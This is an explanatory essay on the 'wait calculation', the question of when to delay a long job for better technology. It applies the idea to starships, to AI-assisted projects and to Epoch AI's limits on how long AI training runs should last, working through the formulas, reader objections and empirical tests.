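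Hardware that trains 100 versions side by side may be able to run many copies at once but not one copy 100 times as fast. Developers might end up with about a thousand AIs working at human speed, or a hundred at ten times human speed. Either group would be a large workforce, but it would differ from a single mind that does a thousand years of thinking in a year.

#### How much experience a person really needs

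The post's author replied that even a 20-year-old has not needed 20 subjective years of training, since people spend much of that time asleep or watching television, and doubted that every second was necessary. The author also expected the first human-level AI to run at about human speed on a machine costing at least $10 million, and to get faster only as hardware improved.

The reply matters because the predicted speed, as a multiple of human speed, is g times the number of subjective years of experience the AI needs, so each additional year adds 0.46. An AI that needed five years would run at 2.3 times human speed on its training machine, and one that needed three years would run at 1.4 times. If two years were enough, it would run slightly slower than a person.

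An AI might also learn more slowly than people do and need much more experience. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post on trends in AI computing, uses two milestones, equal to 18 and 300 years of a human brain's computing. By the commenter's reasoning, these imply speeds of about 8 and 139 times human speed. This plausible range is too wide for "ten times" to be a useful forecast, but the finishing date varies far less. If the early team's machine works at the brain's speed, the late team could finish the 18-year job after 6.7 years and the 300-year job after 12.8.

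The commenter did not think the hardware-bound case was the most likely one, because researchers had no algorithm that only needed a bigger computer. The commenter thought the supercomputers of the time could already simulate every synapse in a brain in real time, at about 10^17 operations a second. The post's author put the requirement closer to 10^19. That hundredfold difference amounts to ten years of hardware progress at the rate they both assumed, so they disagreed about whether hardware was the obstacle.

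In one scenario in the post, Google finishes training the first human-level AI after five years of "arduous effort", and the result is about as intelligent as a five-year-old child. The waiting argument calls this scenario into question. If those five years were a single run on one machine, and speed doubled every 18 months, a rival with the same budget could wait 1.8 years to start and still finish a year before Google. The scenario makes more sense if the five years include research and a series of shorter runs.

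Today's AI systems do tend to work faster than people. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa writes that when AIs solve a task they are "usually much faster than humans". He co-wrote a paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measuring the length of tasks AIs can complete by how long those tasks take people. This fits the direction of the commenter's prediction but only weakly supports the reasoning behind it, because developers did not produce these systems by giving them a human childhood at ten times the normal speed.

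### How the premise compares with today's training

Developers now train the strongest models in months by running very large numbers of chips in parallel. Each chip or group of chips can process different text, and the developers combine what the model learns from all of it. A person must have experiences one after another, so the length of a childhood is weak evidence of how long a training run must take.

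The amount of computation doesn't imply a twenty-year training run either. Bostrom's estimates of the brain's power range from 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain would perform between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^25 operations in that time. Developers have already used more than 10^26 FLOP in single training runs. A run that only had to match a brain's twenty years of computing would now take far less than the 26-month threshold, so nobody would have a reason to wait.

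A human-level AI could need much more than that. Suppose a developer's machines complete its largest run in four months. A job that would take the same machines twenty years is 60 times as large. The developer could buy more chips, look for better methods or wait, and would probably do some of each. Any of these would be better than running the original machines for twenty years.

Developers also don't know in advance how much computation a human-level AI needs, just as Metcalfe didn't know how much his stars would need. A team that hasn't trained anything can't be sure that N is 20 years, so it can't work out when to start.

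The premise fits best where an AI has to learn from slow events in the world. After training a model on text, developers have it attempt tasks and reward it for success. They can speed this up when a computer can check the results, as it often can in software or mathematics, because the model can make thousands of attempts at once. But a system that learned to design clinical trials from the outcomes of its own trials would have to wait years for each result, however fast its computer was, so its developers would gain nothing by delaying that part of the training until computers were faster.

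## Starships and projects that a later start can overtake

In A. E. van Vogt's short story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and finds it already settled by people who left Earth later in faster ships.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this problem the incentive trap. As long as travellers expect a later ship to overtake them, they have a reason to stay at home, and a civilisation might never send anyone. His solution, the "wait calculation", is mathematically the same as the Arizona astronomers' formula, with N as the length of the trip at today's speed. A ship that leaves on the best date arrives before every ship that leaves earlier or later, so its crew has no reason to wait longer.

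### The trip to Barnard's Star

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar flight, he starts with a ship that travels at 150 kilometres a second and would take 12,000 years to get there. If the speed of new ships doubles every 100 years, voyagers could wait 690 years, make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now.

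They can do slightly better by leaving sooner. Kennedy, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), puts the best departure about 635 years from now if growth continues at about 1.4% a year. The trip would then take 145 years, so the ship would arrive 780 years from now. A ship that left today would be only 5% of the way there when the later one set out, and the later one would pass it within eight years.

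Kennedy's trip of 145 years fits a speed that doubles every 100 years, which grows by 0.7% a year and makes 1/g 144 years. If speed grew by 1.4% a year, g would be 0.0139 and 1/g would be 72 years, half the length of the trip. The 1.4% must therefore describe something that grows twice as fast as speed.

The quantity that grows is most likely energy. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a ship needs four times the energy to go twice as fast. If the energy available for a ship grows by 1.4% a year, perhaps in step with the economy, its speed grows at half that rate. The best trip then lasts 2/g years if g is the annual growth rate of energy, or equivalently 1/g years if g is the annual growth rate of speed. If speed itself grew by 1.4% a year, the voyagers should wait 368 years and travel for 72.

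Voyagers who followed the misworded rule would wait 1/g, or 144 years, and then travel for 4,400 years in a ship 2.72 times as fast as today's. They would arrive about 3,800 years after the ship that left at the best time.

The plan also needs growth to last for 635 years. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) describes Kennedy's argument that growth recovers even from catastrophes. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and the population didn't recover until 1600, but by then Europeans had sailed around the world. Paul Gilster, who writes the site and trained as a medievalist, found this optimism hard to accept.

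Kennedy also thinks it is irrational to wait for a breakthrough, and he doubts that one discovery will change the overall rate of growth. If growth slows, leaving earlier may be better. For example, if speed started doubling every 200 years instead of every 100, any trip shorter than 289 years would be worth starting at once.

### Faster growth and the speed of light

René Heller, of the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research in Germany, estimated how quickly top speeds have grown in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017). He compared a steam locomotive that moved at about one metre a second in 1804 with the space probe Voyager 1, which was leaving the solar system at 17,000 metres a second in 2015. Over those 211 years, top speed grew by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years.

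At that rate 1/g is 21.7 years, which Heller calls the "incentive travel time". If a ship can already make a trip in less time than this, it should leave now. Kennedy's 12,000-year trip would be worth starting in less than 140 years, and it would then take just over 20. (Heller describes Kennedy's 1.4% as growth in speed and reports a best total of 712 years, which fits neither reading of the figure.)

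The growth rate is easy to get wrong. Appell (2020), in *Q*, redid the calculation for Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, using a horse's speed of 27 metres a second in 1800 and a space probe's 24,000 in 2010. He got a growth rate of 0.0069, almost the same as Kennedy's, and an arrival 996 years from now. But those two speeds imply a rate of 0.032, which would bring the arrival forward to about 260 years from now.

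Ships also can't travel faster than light, so Heller assumes that energy, rather than speed, keeps growing exponentially, at twice the historical rate for speed. The speed of slow ships still grows at almost the historical rate, but near the speed of light, extra energy adds less and less speed.

He applies this to Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to send probes weighing a few grams to the stars at 20% of the speed of light. The nominal launch date is around 2040. At that speed a probe would reach Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, in about 21.5 years. That is just under the 21.7-year threshold, so the probe should leave as soon as the technology works.

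For a more distant star, waiting would still help. 70 Ophiuchi is 16.6 light years away, so the trip would take 83 years at Starshot's first speed. Heller finds it best to wait 25 years and leave at 57% of the speed of light, for a trip of 29 years. The threshold has risen from 21.7 years to 29 because speed grows more slowly as it approaches the speed of light. At 57% of the speed of light, the same growth in energy raises speed by only about 3.5% a year.

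### A twenty-year trip and a twenty-year computation

The table compares what someone should do with a twenty-year job at three rates of improvement.

| What improves | Gain per year | 1/g (years) | Best wait for a 20-year job (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer speed per dollar, doubling in 18 months | 59% | 2.16 | 4.8 |
| Speed of vehicles, Heller's estimate | 4.72% | 21.7 | 0 |
| Speed of starships, Kennedy's example | 0.7% | 144 | 0 |

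A twenty-year job is worth delaying only if speed grows by more than 5.1% a year. Computers have improved much faster than that, but Heller's estimate for vehicles is slightly below it. If one of his two historical speeds were wrong by a factor of two, 1/g, the length above which a trip is worth delaying, could be between about 20 and 23 years. Even at 20 years, delaying the 21.5-year trip to Alpha Centauri would bring the arrival forward by less than three weeks.

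A more serious problem is that spacecraft speeds may have stopped growing. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that Heller dates Voyager 1's speed to 2015, although the probe launched in the 1970s. They also objected that spacecraft leaving Earth have hardly got faster since the 1960s. If speeds are no longer growing, waiting cannot shorten any trip.

Heller does not claim that the trend will continue. On his figures, the trend would not reach 20% of the speed of light until 2191, so Starshot would be about 150 years ahead of it. Such a jump would happen only if people chose to build the lasers and probes rather than wait.

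A reader of Centauri Dreams made this point from experience. In 1982 he ran a year-long computation on a $100,000 machine, and he could later have repeated it in under two hours on a $400 home computer. Waiting would have worked for him because other people were developing the hardware. If every buyer had waited, the sales that paid for better computers would have collapsed. The wait calculation assumes progress will happen anyway, which is more reasonable for one customer than for a whole civilisation.

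### Projects that AI may soon do faster

In early 2024, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School applied the idea to human projects in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published in One Useful Thing. He and a game designer had built a board game that usually helped teams come up with a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. They were discussing an improved version when OpenAI released GPT-4. Mollick instead wrote instructions that let the AI produce a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes.

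He writes that "we could have waited", but admits that this is an oversimplification, because he could not have built the AI version without first learning how to make the games. He calls this danger of waiting a "learning trap". He also uses "incentive trap" to mean that people may put off everything in the hope that AI will do it someday, which is slightly different from Kennedy's problem.

Mollick suggests comparing the time that better AI would save with the time spent waiting for it. This is a break-even test, so it doesn't show when to stop waiting.

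*You should delay engineering-heavy research*, an early 2025 LessWrong post by someone who works on AI safety, suggests assuming that the time needed for coding halves every year. It recommends that researchers explain, before starting a large project, why it has to happen now, given that on that assumption the engineering would take a quarter of the time in two years.

At that rate 1/g is about 17 months, so by the usual rule, any coding project that would take less time than that should start at once. A one-year project started today finishes in 12 months. If the researcher waits two years, the work takes three months but finishes 27 months from now. The delay saves nine months of work, but the project finishes 15 months later.

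The post's advice still makes sense for someone who has other work to do while waiting, and the author says that AI safety researchers often have more ideas than time. Suppose a researcher has a year of coding and a year of interviews to do, and better AI would not speed up the interviews. Doing the coding first takes two years, while doing the interviews first takes a year and a half, because by then better AI has cut the coding to six months.

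### Changing tools partway through

The most direct reply to Mollick came from a reader of One Useful Thing, who argued that voyagers cannot fit an engine invented on Earth after they leave, but a team can switch to a new AI model partway through a project. The team would also keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. The reader suggested that the lesson may be to "be ready to adopt progress as it arrives".

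Adopting better tools during a project can save a lot of time. Suppose a project needs three years of coding with today's tools, and the time required halves every year. A team that had to keep the tools it started with should wait about a year before starting, and would finish two and a half years from now. A team that started today and adopted every improvement immediately would finish in about 19 months. An AI developer would gain the same advantage by moving a training run to newer machines, but switching coding tools usually costs far less than replacing a computer.

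Some projects are more like the starship. The researcher who wrote the LessWrong post looked back at their 2024 papers and judged that half were mistimed. One studied attacks and defences on AI models that were soon out of date. Better coding tools could not have prevented this, because the findings depended on the models tested. The researcher also felt like a stronger researcher after doing the work, and doubted they could have improved this way without the practice.

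Another of Mollick's readers, who was writing a novel, now plans the plot, characters and setting first and leaves the scenes until later, when a better model may be able to draft them. The reader spends the waiting time on planning, the part that AI does least well.

Human projects can also have limits on how much they can be sped up. Mollick began one academic paper in 2006 and published it in December 2016, and faster writing would not have removed all of that delay. The LessWrong post makes an exception for research meant to influence policy or start a new research agenda, because ideas take time to spread. Starting such work late leaves less time for anyone to act on it.

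### Two proofs that AI finished first

In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means translating it into a language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, produced a complete formal proof in 11 days, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard wrote about it under the headline "Anthropic has beaten me to it".

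This doesn't mean Buzzard should have waited, because Claude's proof built partly on work from the Imperial project, as Anthropic acknowledges. Starting early also didn't prevent him from adopting better tools. In his slides for an April 2026 talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026), he already planned to discuss how automatic formalisation might help the project later.

A second example shows that early work can also become less necessary. Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, and the mathematician Maryna Viazovska started a project to formalise her proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Their team wrote a detailed plan of the 8-dimensional proof and formalised part of the proof. Gauss, an AI from the start-up Math, Inc., then helped finish the formalisation in five days, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing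 formalized with AI*.

Hariharan was not pleased. "It was our project; we put a lot of work into it", he says in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. The team had set aside part of the job for a student's thesis. For the 24-dimensional proof, Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. says the company gave its AI, Gauss, only the published paper. Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of code without a human team's plan to follow.

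## Epoch AI's limit on the length of training runs

AI developers can also lose to a rival who starts later. In *The longest training run*, published by Epoch AI in August 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used this risk to estimate the longest a developer should train a single model. They concluded that large runs would probably last less than 14 or 15 months, because a longer run would lose to one that began later with better chips and methods. They have revised the calculation three times since, most recently in May 2026. Their answers now range from 6.5 months to 3.6 years, depending on what improves during the wait and whether the developer can add chips after starting.

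### The most computation by a given date

The Arizona astronomers took the amount of work as given and looked for the earliest finish. Sevilla and colleagues take the finishing date, T, as given and look for the start that gets the most computation out of a fixed budget. A team that waits s years buys a machine e^(gs) times as fast as today's and has T − s years left to use it. Measured in years of computing on today's machine, it completes:

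work = e^(gs) × (T − s)

The derivative with respect to s is zero at the best start:

e^(gs) × [g(T − s) − 1] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be. T − s is the run length, L, and it therefore equals 1/g.

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the price-performance of graphics chips doubled every 2.46 years. At that rate, g is 0.281 and the best run lasts 3.6 years. This is longer than the astronomers' 26 months because hardware was improving more slowly than they had assumed.

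The post's example is a developer in 2022 with $1 billion to spend and a deadline of 2030. Chips then performed about 63 billion FLOP per second per dollar. If they always ran at that speed, a run started immediately would complete 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP by the deadline. A run started in the middle of 2026 would complete 2.5 × 10^28, the most for any start date, and one started in 2029 would complete 1.4 × 10^28.

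The fixed-deadline problem is the reverse of the fixed-job problem. With a deadline ten years away and g at 0.281, the best plan is to wait 6.4 years and run for 3.6, which does as much work as today's machine would do in 21.8 years. A team that wanted to finish a job of that size as early as possible would choose the same wait and the same run. It would calculate the wait from the size of the job, whereas a team with a deadline T years away subtracts the length of the run, 1/g, from T. If T is less than 1/g, the team with the deadline should start today.

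Following the misworded rule and waiting 1/g is right only if the deadline is 2/g away, which is 7.1 years at this rate. If the deadline were ten years away, a team that waited 1/g would do four-fifths of the work it could have done, and if it were twenty years away, about an eighth.

A run can be half or twice the best length and still do most of the possible work. A run half as long as the best one does 82% as much work, and a run twice as long does 74%. Longer runs lose much more, and one four times as long does only 20%.

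### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

Chips and training methods both improve while a developer waits, and AI companies have been spending more on each new model. If all three trends are exponential, their effects multiply, so their growth rates add up, and the best run length is 1 divided by the total growth rate.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated progress in algorithms from OpenAI's 2020 study of AI efficiency, which found that reaching the same result took 44 times less computation after seven years. This is a growth rate of ln 44 / 7, or 0.541 a year. Adding the hardware rate gives 0.822, which shortens the best run length from 3.6 years to 1.2 years. The 14 or 15 months in their headline comes from this figure.

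Epoch AI's researchers call the rate of algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in the model. The 44-fold figure comes from computer vision, and they suspected that some kinds of algorithmic progress had been faster. Faster progress would make the best training run even shorter.

Epoch AI estimated how fast budgets were growing from the total computation in large training runs, which was doubling every 6.3 months. That is a continuous growth rate of 1.31 per year. They subtracted 0.281 for better hardware, which left 1.03 for investment, so budgets were growing 2.8-fold every year. Some of the growth in computation came from longer runs, but they judged that effect small and left it out.

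The table gives Epoch AI's current results. In the last two rows, the developer can spend new money on extra chips during the run.

| What improves | Growth rates | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.281 + 0.541 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 0.281 + 1.03 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 0.281 + 0.541 + 1.03 | 6.5 months |
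| Hardware and budget, adding chips | only 0.281 matters | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget, adding chips | all three, but not as a sum | 10.2 months |

The post also contains lower figures. Its opening gives a limit of 3 months for developers who can't upgrade their hardware, and its conclusion gives a range that starts at 2.5 months. Both date from the original version, in which Sevilla and colleagues got 2.5 months for the case that includes all three kinds of growth. They had used 3.84 for investment instead of 1.03, as if budgets grew 47-fold every year. After a reader noticed the mistake, they corrected the result to 6.5 months in June 2023, but they didn't update the text around the table.

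### Adding chips during the run

The 9.1-month limit relies on the odd assumption that a developer never adds to a training run's budget after the run starts. Under this assumption, a developer that starts next year commits 2.8 times as much money as one that starts today. But the developer that starts today could also spend next year's money, when it arrives, on more chips for the run.

To see what difference this makes, write gH for the growth rate of hardware, gI for investment and gA for algorithms. The developer spends everything it has at the start and then spends new money on the latest chips as soon as it comes in, keeping all the old ones. Its total work by the deadline is:

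e^((gH + gI)s) × (T − s) + ∫ gI × e^((gH + gI)u) × (T − u) du, with u running from s to T

The first term is the computation done by the chips bought at the start. The integral adds the computation done by chips bought later, which run from the day they arrive until the deadline. When Sevilla and colleagues differentiate this with respect to s, the investment terms cancel and leave gH × L = 1. The best run length is 3.6 years, the same as for a fixed budget.

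The terms cancel because a delay doesn't bring in extra money. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to start today or in a month. Either way, it will receive the next month's money and spend it then. The delay only changes when it spends the money it already has, and the only reason to wait to spend that is that chips are getting better.

The 3.6-year figure is a much weaker guide here than for a fixed budget. If budgets grow 2.8-fold a year, they grow 39-fold over the run, so chips bought on the first day do only about 6% of the work. A developer that started one year before the deadline would still complete 82% of the maximum. It could reasonably give up the remaining 18% to avoid managing a run of more than three years.

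### When the developer cannot change its method

Adding chips to a run is easier than changing how the model learns. Sevilla and colleagues therefore consider a developer that can buy new chips throughout the run but must keep the training method it started with.

They originally treated this as if adding chips simply removed investment from the sum, leaving hardware and algorithms and a limit of 1.2 years. That was too long. In May 2026 they added a full analysis, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which the best run length is the solution of this equation:

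(1 + gA / (gI + gH)) × gH × L + (gA × gI / (gI + gH)²) × (e^((gI + gH)L) − 1) = 1

With the 2022 rates, it becomes:

0.397 × L + 0.324 × (e^(1.311L) − 1) = 1

L appears both inside and outside the exponential, so the easiest way to solve the equation is to try values. The left side is 0.50 at half a year, which is too small, and 1.28 at a full year, which is too large. At 0.849 years, the two terms are 0.337 and 0.663, which add up to 1. The best run therefore lasts 0.849 years, or 10.2 months.

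For a run of 10.2 months, the gains from starting a day later equal the loss. The delay loses one day of work by the machine the developer starts with. Better chips recover 0.24 of that day (0.281 × 0.849), because they improve only the initial purchase. With the chips added along the way, the whole run does as much work as the initial machine would do in 1.41 years. A better method improves all of that work, including the work of chips not yet bought, so it recovers the other 0.76 of a day (0.541 × 1.41).

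This is also why the limit is shorter than 1.2 years. The more chips the developer expects to add, the more of its computation depends on the method it chooses at the start, so it gains more by waiting for a better one.

In its 2025 update of the rates, Epoch AI got a limit of 8.6 months from improvements in hardware and algorithms alone. It left out rising budgets, partly because developers can add chips during a run. If budgets still grew at the 2022 rate and the method stayed fixed, the limit would fall to about 6.6 months.

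### Teams that rent

All these limits assume that the developer buys its chips. A team that rents with a fixed total budget can use twice as many machines for half as long at the same cost. If the job divides perfectly among machines, the shorter run does the same amount of work, so only the rental price at the time matters. As long as rental prices keep falling, the best plan is to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous number of machines for a very short time.

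Suppose the deadline is a year away and the rent for a given speed falls at the hardware rate of 0.281 per year. A team that trains on the last day gets 32% more computation than one that trains all year at a price fixed at the start. If the year-long team pays the market rate as it falls, the advantage shrinks to 15%. Algorithmic progress makes a much larger difference. If the year-long run must keep its original method, the last-day run is worth nearly twice as much, even when both teams pay market rates.

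A team that rents computers for a fixed job on a fixed budget should wait only until it can afford the job. If the job would cost twice the budget at today's rents, the team would have to wait two and a half years at the same rate of improvement, and could then finish almost at once.

#### The supply of chips

Sevilla and colleagues apply the renting argument only to runs that need a small share of the available machines. The largest runs need far too many machines for it to apply. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips for around two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Doing the same work in a day would take almost a million chips, and in an hour about 23 million.

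There are not that many chips to hire. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100s, the type of chip used to train Llama 3.1. OpenAI had the use of the equivalent of about 1.7 million. Other customers were already using most of the rest, and the chips' owners need income from them all year, so they can't leave them idle until a developer wants them for the day before a deadline.

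OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, but not by the day. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site. A developer with a contract like that pays for the chips even when they are idle. This makes it much more like an owner than a daily renter, so the limits for buyers are a better guide to what it should do.

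Scarcity can also push rents up. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Even the H100, which went on sale in 2022, became more expensive. Its hourly rent rose by 22% in a month to reach $3.28 in September 2026, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, on a Korean news site. By late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

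If the rent for a given speed rose by 30% a year, a dollar would buy the most computation today, so a team that cared only about the amount of computation should start at once. Algorithmic progress would still give the team a reason to wait, because at the 2022 rate methods improve by 72% a year, which more than makes up for the higher rent.

#### Limits to parallel training

A training run would take time even with unlimited chips, because each update to the model's parameters depends on the previous one. In each update, or step, the chips process a batch of text and share their results.

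Epoch AI uses this to calculate the shortest possible run. Take a model with P parameters that learns from 20P tokens (words or pieces of words), in batches of B tokens. Training it takes 20P / B steps. In each step, the data passes forwards and then backwards through the model's n layers, with two large multiplications per layer in each direction. The chips have to exchange results after every multiplication. If an exchange takes at least t seconds, the run must last at least:

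(20P / B) × 4nt

This formula does not include the number of chips, so adding more cannot shorten the run any further. With 120 layers, 9 microseconds per exchange and batches of 4 million tokens, each step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. A three-month run could then train a model of at most about 400 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a limit Epoch AI calls the latency wall.

Halving the training time cuts the largest possible run to a quarter, because the computation needed to train a model this way grows with the square of its size. If the batches and the number of layers stay the same, the maximum is about 10^29 FLOP for a one-week run and 1.9 × 10^27 for a one-day run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least about five and a half hours.

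Training becomes inefficient well before it reaches the wall. As developers spread a run over more chips, the chips spend a larger share of their time moving data instead of computing. Epoch AI estimates that a three-month run on 2024 chips and networks would lose efficiency beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

Larger batches would help, since each step would contain more work to share out. But above a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding more text to each batch teaches the model less and less. Nobody outside the leading labs knows exactly what that size is for the largest models. If batches can grow as fast as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

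These limits rule out a last-minute run of an hour, but they leave plenty of room to shorten a run from months to weeks. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, a renter would probably run out of available chips long before reaching the latency wall.

### Why assume a deadline?

AI developers often have no fixed deadline and may be willing to wait longer for a better model. Sevilla and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't require developers to plan for one. They picture many labs starting runs at different times. Of all the models released in a given quarter, the one trained with the most computation will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. If the models trained with the most computation are also the most impressive, the most impressive models will come from runs of roughly the best length, even if nobody chose that length deliberately.

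Suppose four labs have the same access to money, chips and methods, and all release a model on the same day. If all three kinds of progress continue at their 2022 rates and no lab adds chips mid-run, a lab that trains for 6.5 months gets the most effective computation. A lab that trains for three months or a year gets 79% as much, and one that trains for two years gets only 25%.

The argument works well against very long runs but is much less persuasive about the difference between six months and a year, because labs have unequal budgets. A lab with 36% more money could train for twice the best length and still match a rival that trained for exactly the best length. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for cloud computing in 2024 and 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. A lab with an advantage of that size could train for about three times the best length and still match its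 rival.

The deadline matters less than the objection suggests. If a lab instead wants to reach a particular level of performance as soon as possible, its best run length is still 1/g. The model is wrong only if labs want something else, such as a steady series of products or the experience gained from early experiments. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 test of the model against data, disputes that developers choose run lengths the way the model assumes.

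### Failures and uncertainty

Sevilla and colleagues think their figures are probably too high. They borrow from portfolio theory the idea that people who are unsure about the future should avoid tying up money in long projects. They also point out that large runs break down. When Meta trained its OPT language model on 128 linked computers, the team could train for no more than a day or two at a time before something failed.

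Breakdowns of this kind waste money, but they don't necessarily make the best run shorter. If every run loses a fifth of its time to failures, every possible start date loses a fifth of its computation, and the best date stays the same. A risk of losing the whole run does shorten the best run, because longer runs are exposed to it for longer. The rate of such losses adds directly to g, as faster progress would. If a run had an 18% chance per year of failing beyond repair, which corresponds to a rate of 0.2, and hardware and algorithms improved at the 2022 rates, the best length would fall from 14.6 months to 11.7. Developers keep this risk low by regularly saving the state of the model.

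### Changing the method partway through

When the post appeared on LessWrong, several readers asked why a developer couldn't move a half-trained model to better hardware and continue training it there. One added that developers can also resume a saved run with an improved learning method. The same reader thought runs were short mainly because researchers had not settled on the best model designs and because they wanted to publish.

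This is the most serious objection to the 10.2-month limit, which depends on the developer keeping its original method. Suppose instead that it can adopt every improvement immediately, and that each improvement raises the value of whatever it computes from then on. The condition for the best start becomes:

L = ln(1 + gA / gH) / gA

At the 2022 rates this gives 2.0 years, more than twice as long. The limit is still below 3.6 years because the early part of the run uses the poorer methods available at the time and contributes less.

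Another reader suggested naming the argument after Craig Venter. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and in 1998 still had about five years to go. That year, Venter started a company to do the job in two years with newer technology. By this reader's account, the public project had to adopt the newer method too, and both produced a first draft at about the same time. Venter nearly overtook a project with an eight-year head start, but the example supports the objection because the project avoided losing by changing its method partway through.

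The best reply in the comments is that a model designed for the old chips will not make full use of an upgrade. Besides being faster, a new generation of chips may have twice the memory, faster connections or support for less precise arithmetic, and each of these would change the ideal size and shape of the model. Some changes, such as a switch to much simpler arithmetic, could force the developer to throw the old model away.

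The reply's most striking example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Its developers kept changing the design and settings while it trained. At the end they trained a new version, called Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun needed only 20% of the training and won 98% of its games against the original. So the early methods had greatly held back the original, even though its developers adopted each improvement as it came.

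But the developers also said they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons of the first run. This is a problem for the model, which assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not a developer trains anything. A team that waited for the final design of OpenAI Five before training would never have got it unless someone else had done the work. The assumption is more reasonable for a small lab that can learn from others than for the leading labs, whose own runs produce many of the improvements.

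According to the reply, progress is also likely to be uneven. A developer that starts again because of a major advance in chips or methods can adopt everything else that has improved since its last run. If either stagnates, the developer may keep upgrading the old model for longer and then make a bigger jump. Smooth growth rates don't capture this unevenness, but Sevilla and colleagues expect jumps between chip generations to change the best run length by only a few months.

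### Electricity and data

One reader objected that the model leaves out the cost of electricity, and gave the example of a $60 graphics card that draws 300 watts. Running it for a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $270, more than four times its price, and cooling might double that cost.

The developer pays for electricity only while the chips are running, much as a renter pays for chips only while using them. A large electricity bill would therefore move the developer's best plan closer to a renter's, with more chips and a shorter run. But electricity matters much less for expensive AI chips than for a cheap graphics card. A chip that cost $30,000 and drew one kilowatt would use less than $900 of electricity a year at the same electricity price.

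Another reader doubted that developers would always want to use more computation, since they might run out of useful data first. A larger computing budget would then add little, and growth in budgets would be a weaker reason to wait. The reader also expected developers to build new models out of old ones, for example by adding layers to a trained model. The length of a run would then depend on whether the older model's training was counted as part of it.

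### Long runs in secret

A reader also asked why Sevilla and colleagues had published a result that might help developers train more powerful models. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, replied that developers had probably already optimised the length of their runs. He thought the result was more useful to people worried about the risks of AI, because it suggested that nobody would surprise the world with a highly capable model trained in secret for years.

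The reassurance applies to single runs on a fixed plan. A secretive developer has as much reason as anyone to wait for better chips, so it would gain little by starting a ten-year run. But if it could keep adding chips and changing its methods, a two-year run would be close to the best plan at the 2022 rates. The limit on run length also doesn't make it any less likely that a developer could train a series of models in secret, each in less than a year, and use what it learned from one to build the next.

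## How long real training runs have been

Most of the largest training runs on record took about three months, well below the limits of 6.5 months to 3.6 years that Sevilla and colleagues calculated. Developers might be following the waiting argument, or they might have other reasons to finish quickly.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested Epoch AI's model of how long training runs should last, and the results went largely against it. The study came out of a spring mentorship programme in which Epoch AI's researchers advised students from the Harvard AI Safety Team. A user called NickGabs posted it on LessWrong on 6 July 2023.

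### A test on 95 training runs

The study began with 746 training runs from Epoch AI's data. Most had no recorded length, and only 95 were complete enough to use. NickGabs compared them with four versions of the limit, using the growth rates that Epoch AI had estimated by then:

- 42.6 months, if only hardware improves
- 9.96 months, if hardware and algorithms improve
- 9.12 months, if hardware improves and budgets grow
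- 5.4 months, if all three happen

The longest run dated from 2019 and took 4,320 hours, or six months, so it exceeded only the 5.4-month limit. A later list, *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024), gives 296 days, or 9.7 months, for OpenAI Five, the system that played Dota 2. That would exceed the 9.12-month limit as well. Neither breach is strong evidence against the model, because the limits apply to a developer that commits to a plan at the start, and OpenAI kept changing OpenAI Five while it trained.

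The age of the chips is stronger evidence. The average run used a chip released 2.54 years earlier and got about half as much computing per dollar as it would have on the best chip available. For runs of more than 10^20 FLOP, the average age was three years. A developer that starts a run on chips two and a half years old gives up about as much speed as it would gain by waiting two and a half years.

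Many of these developers probably used chips they already owned, or whatever their university or cloud provider had. That can be sensible, but the model treats buying the machine and starting the run as a single decision.

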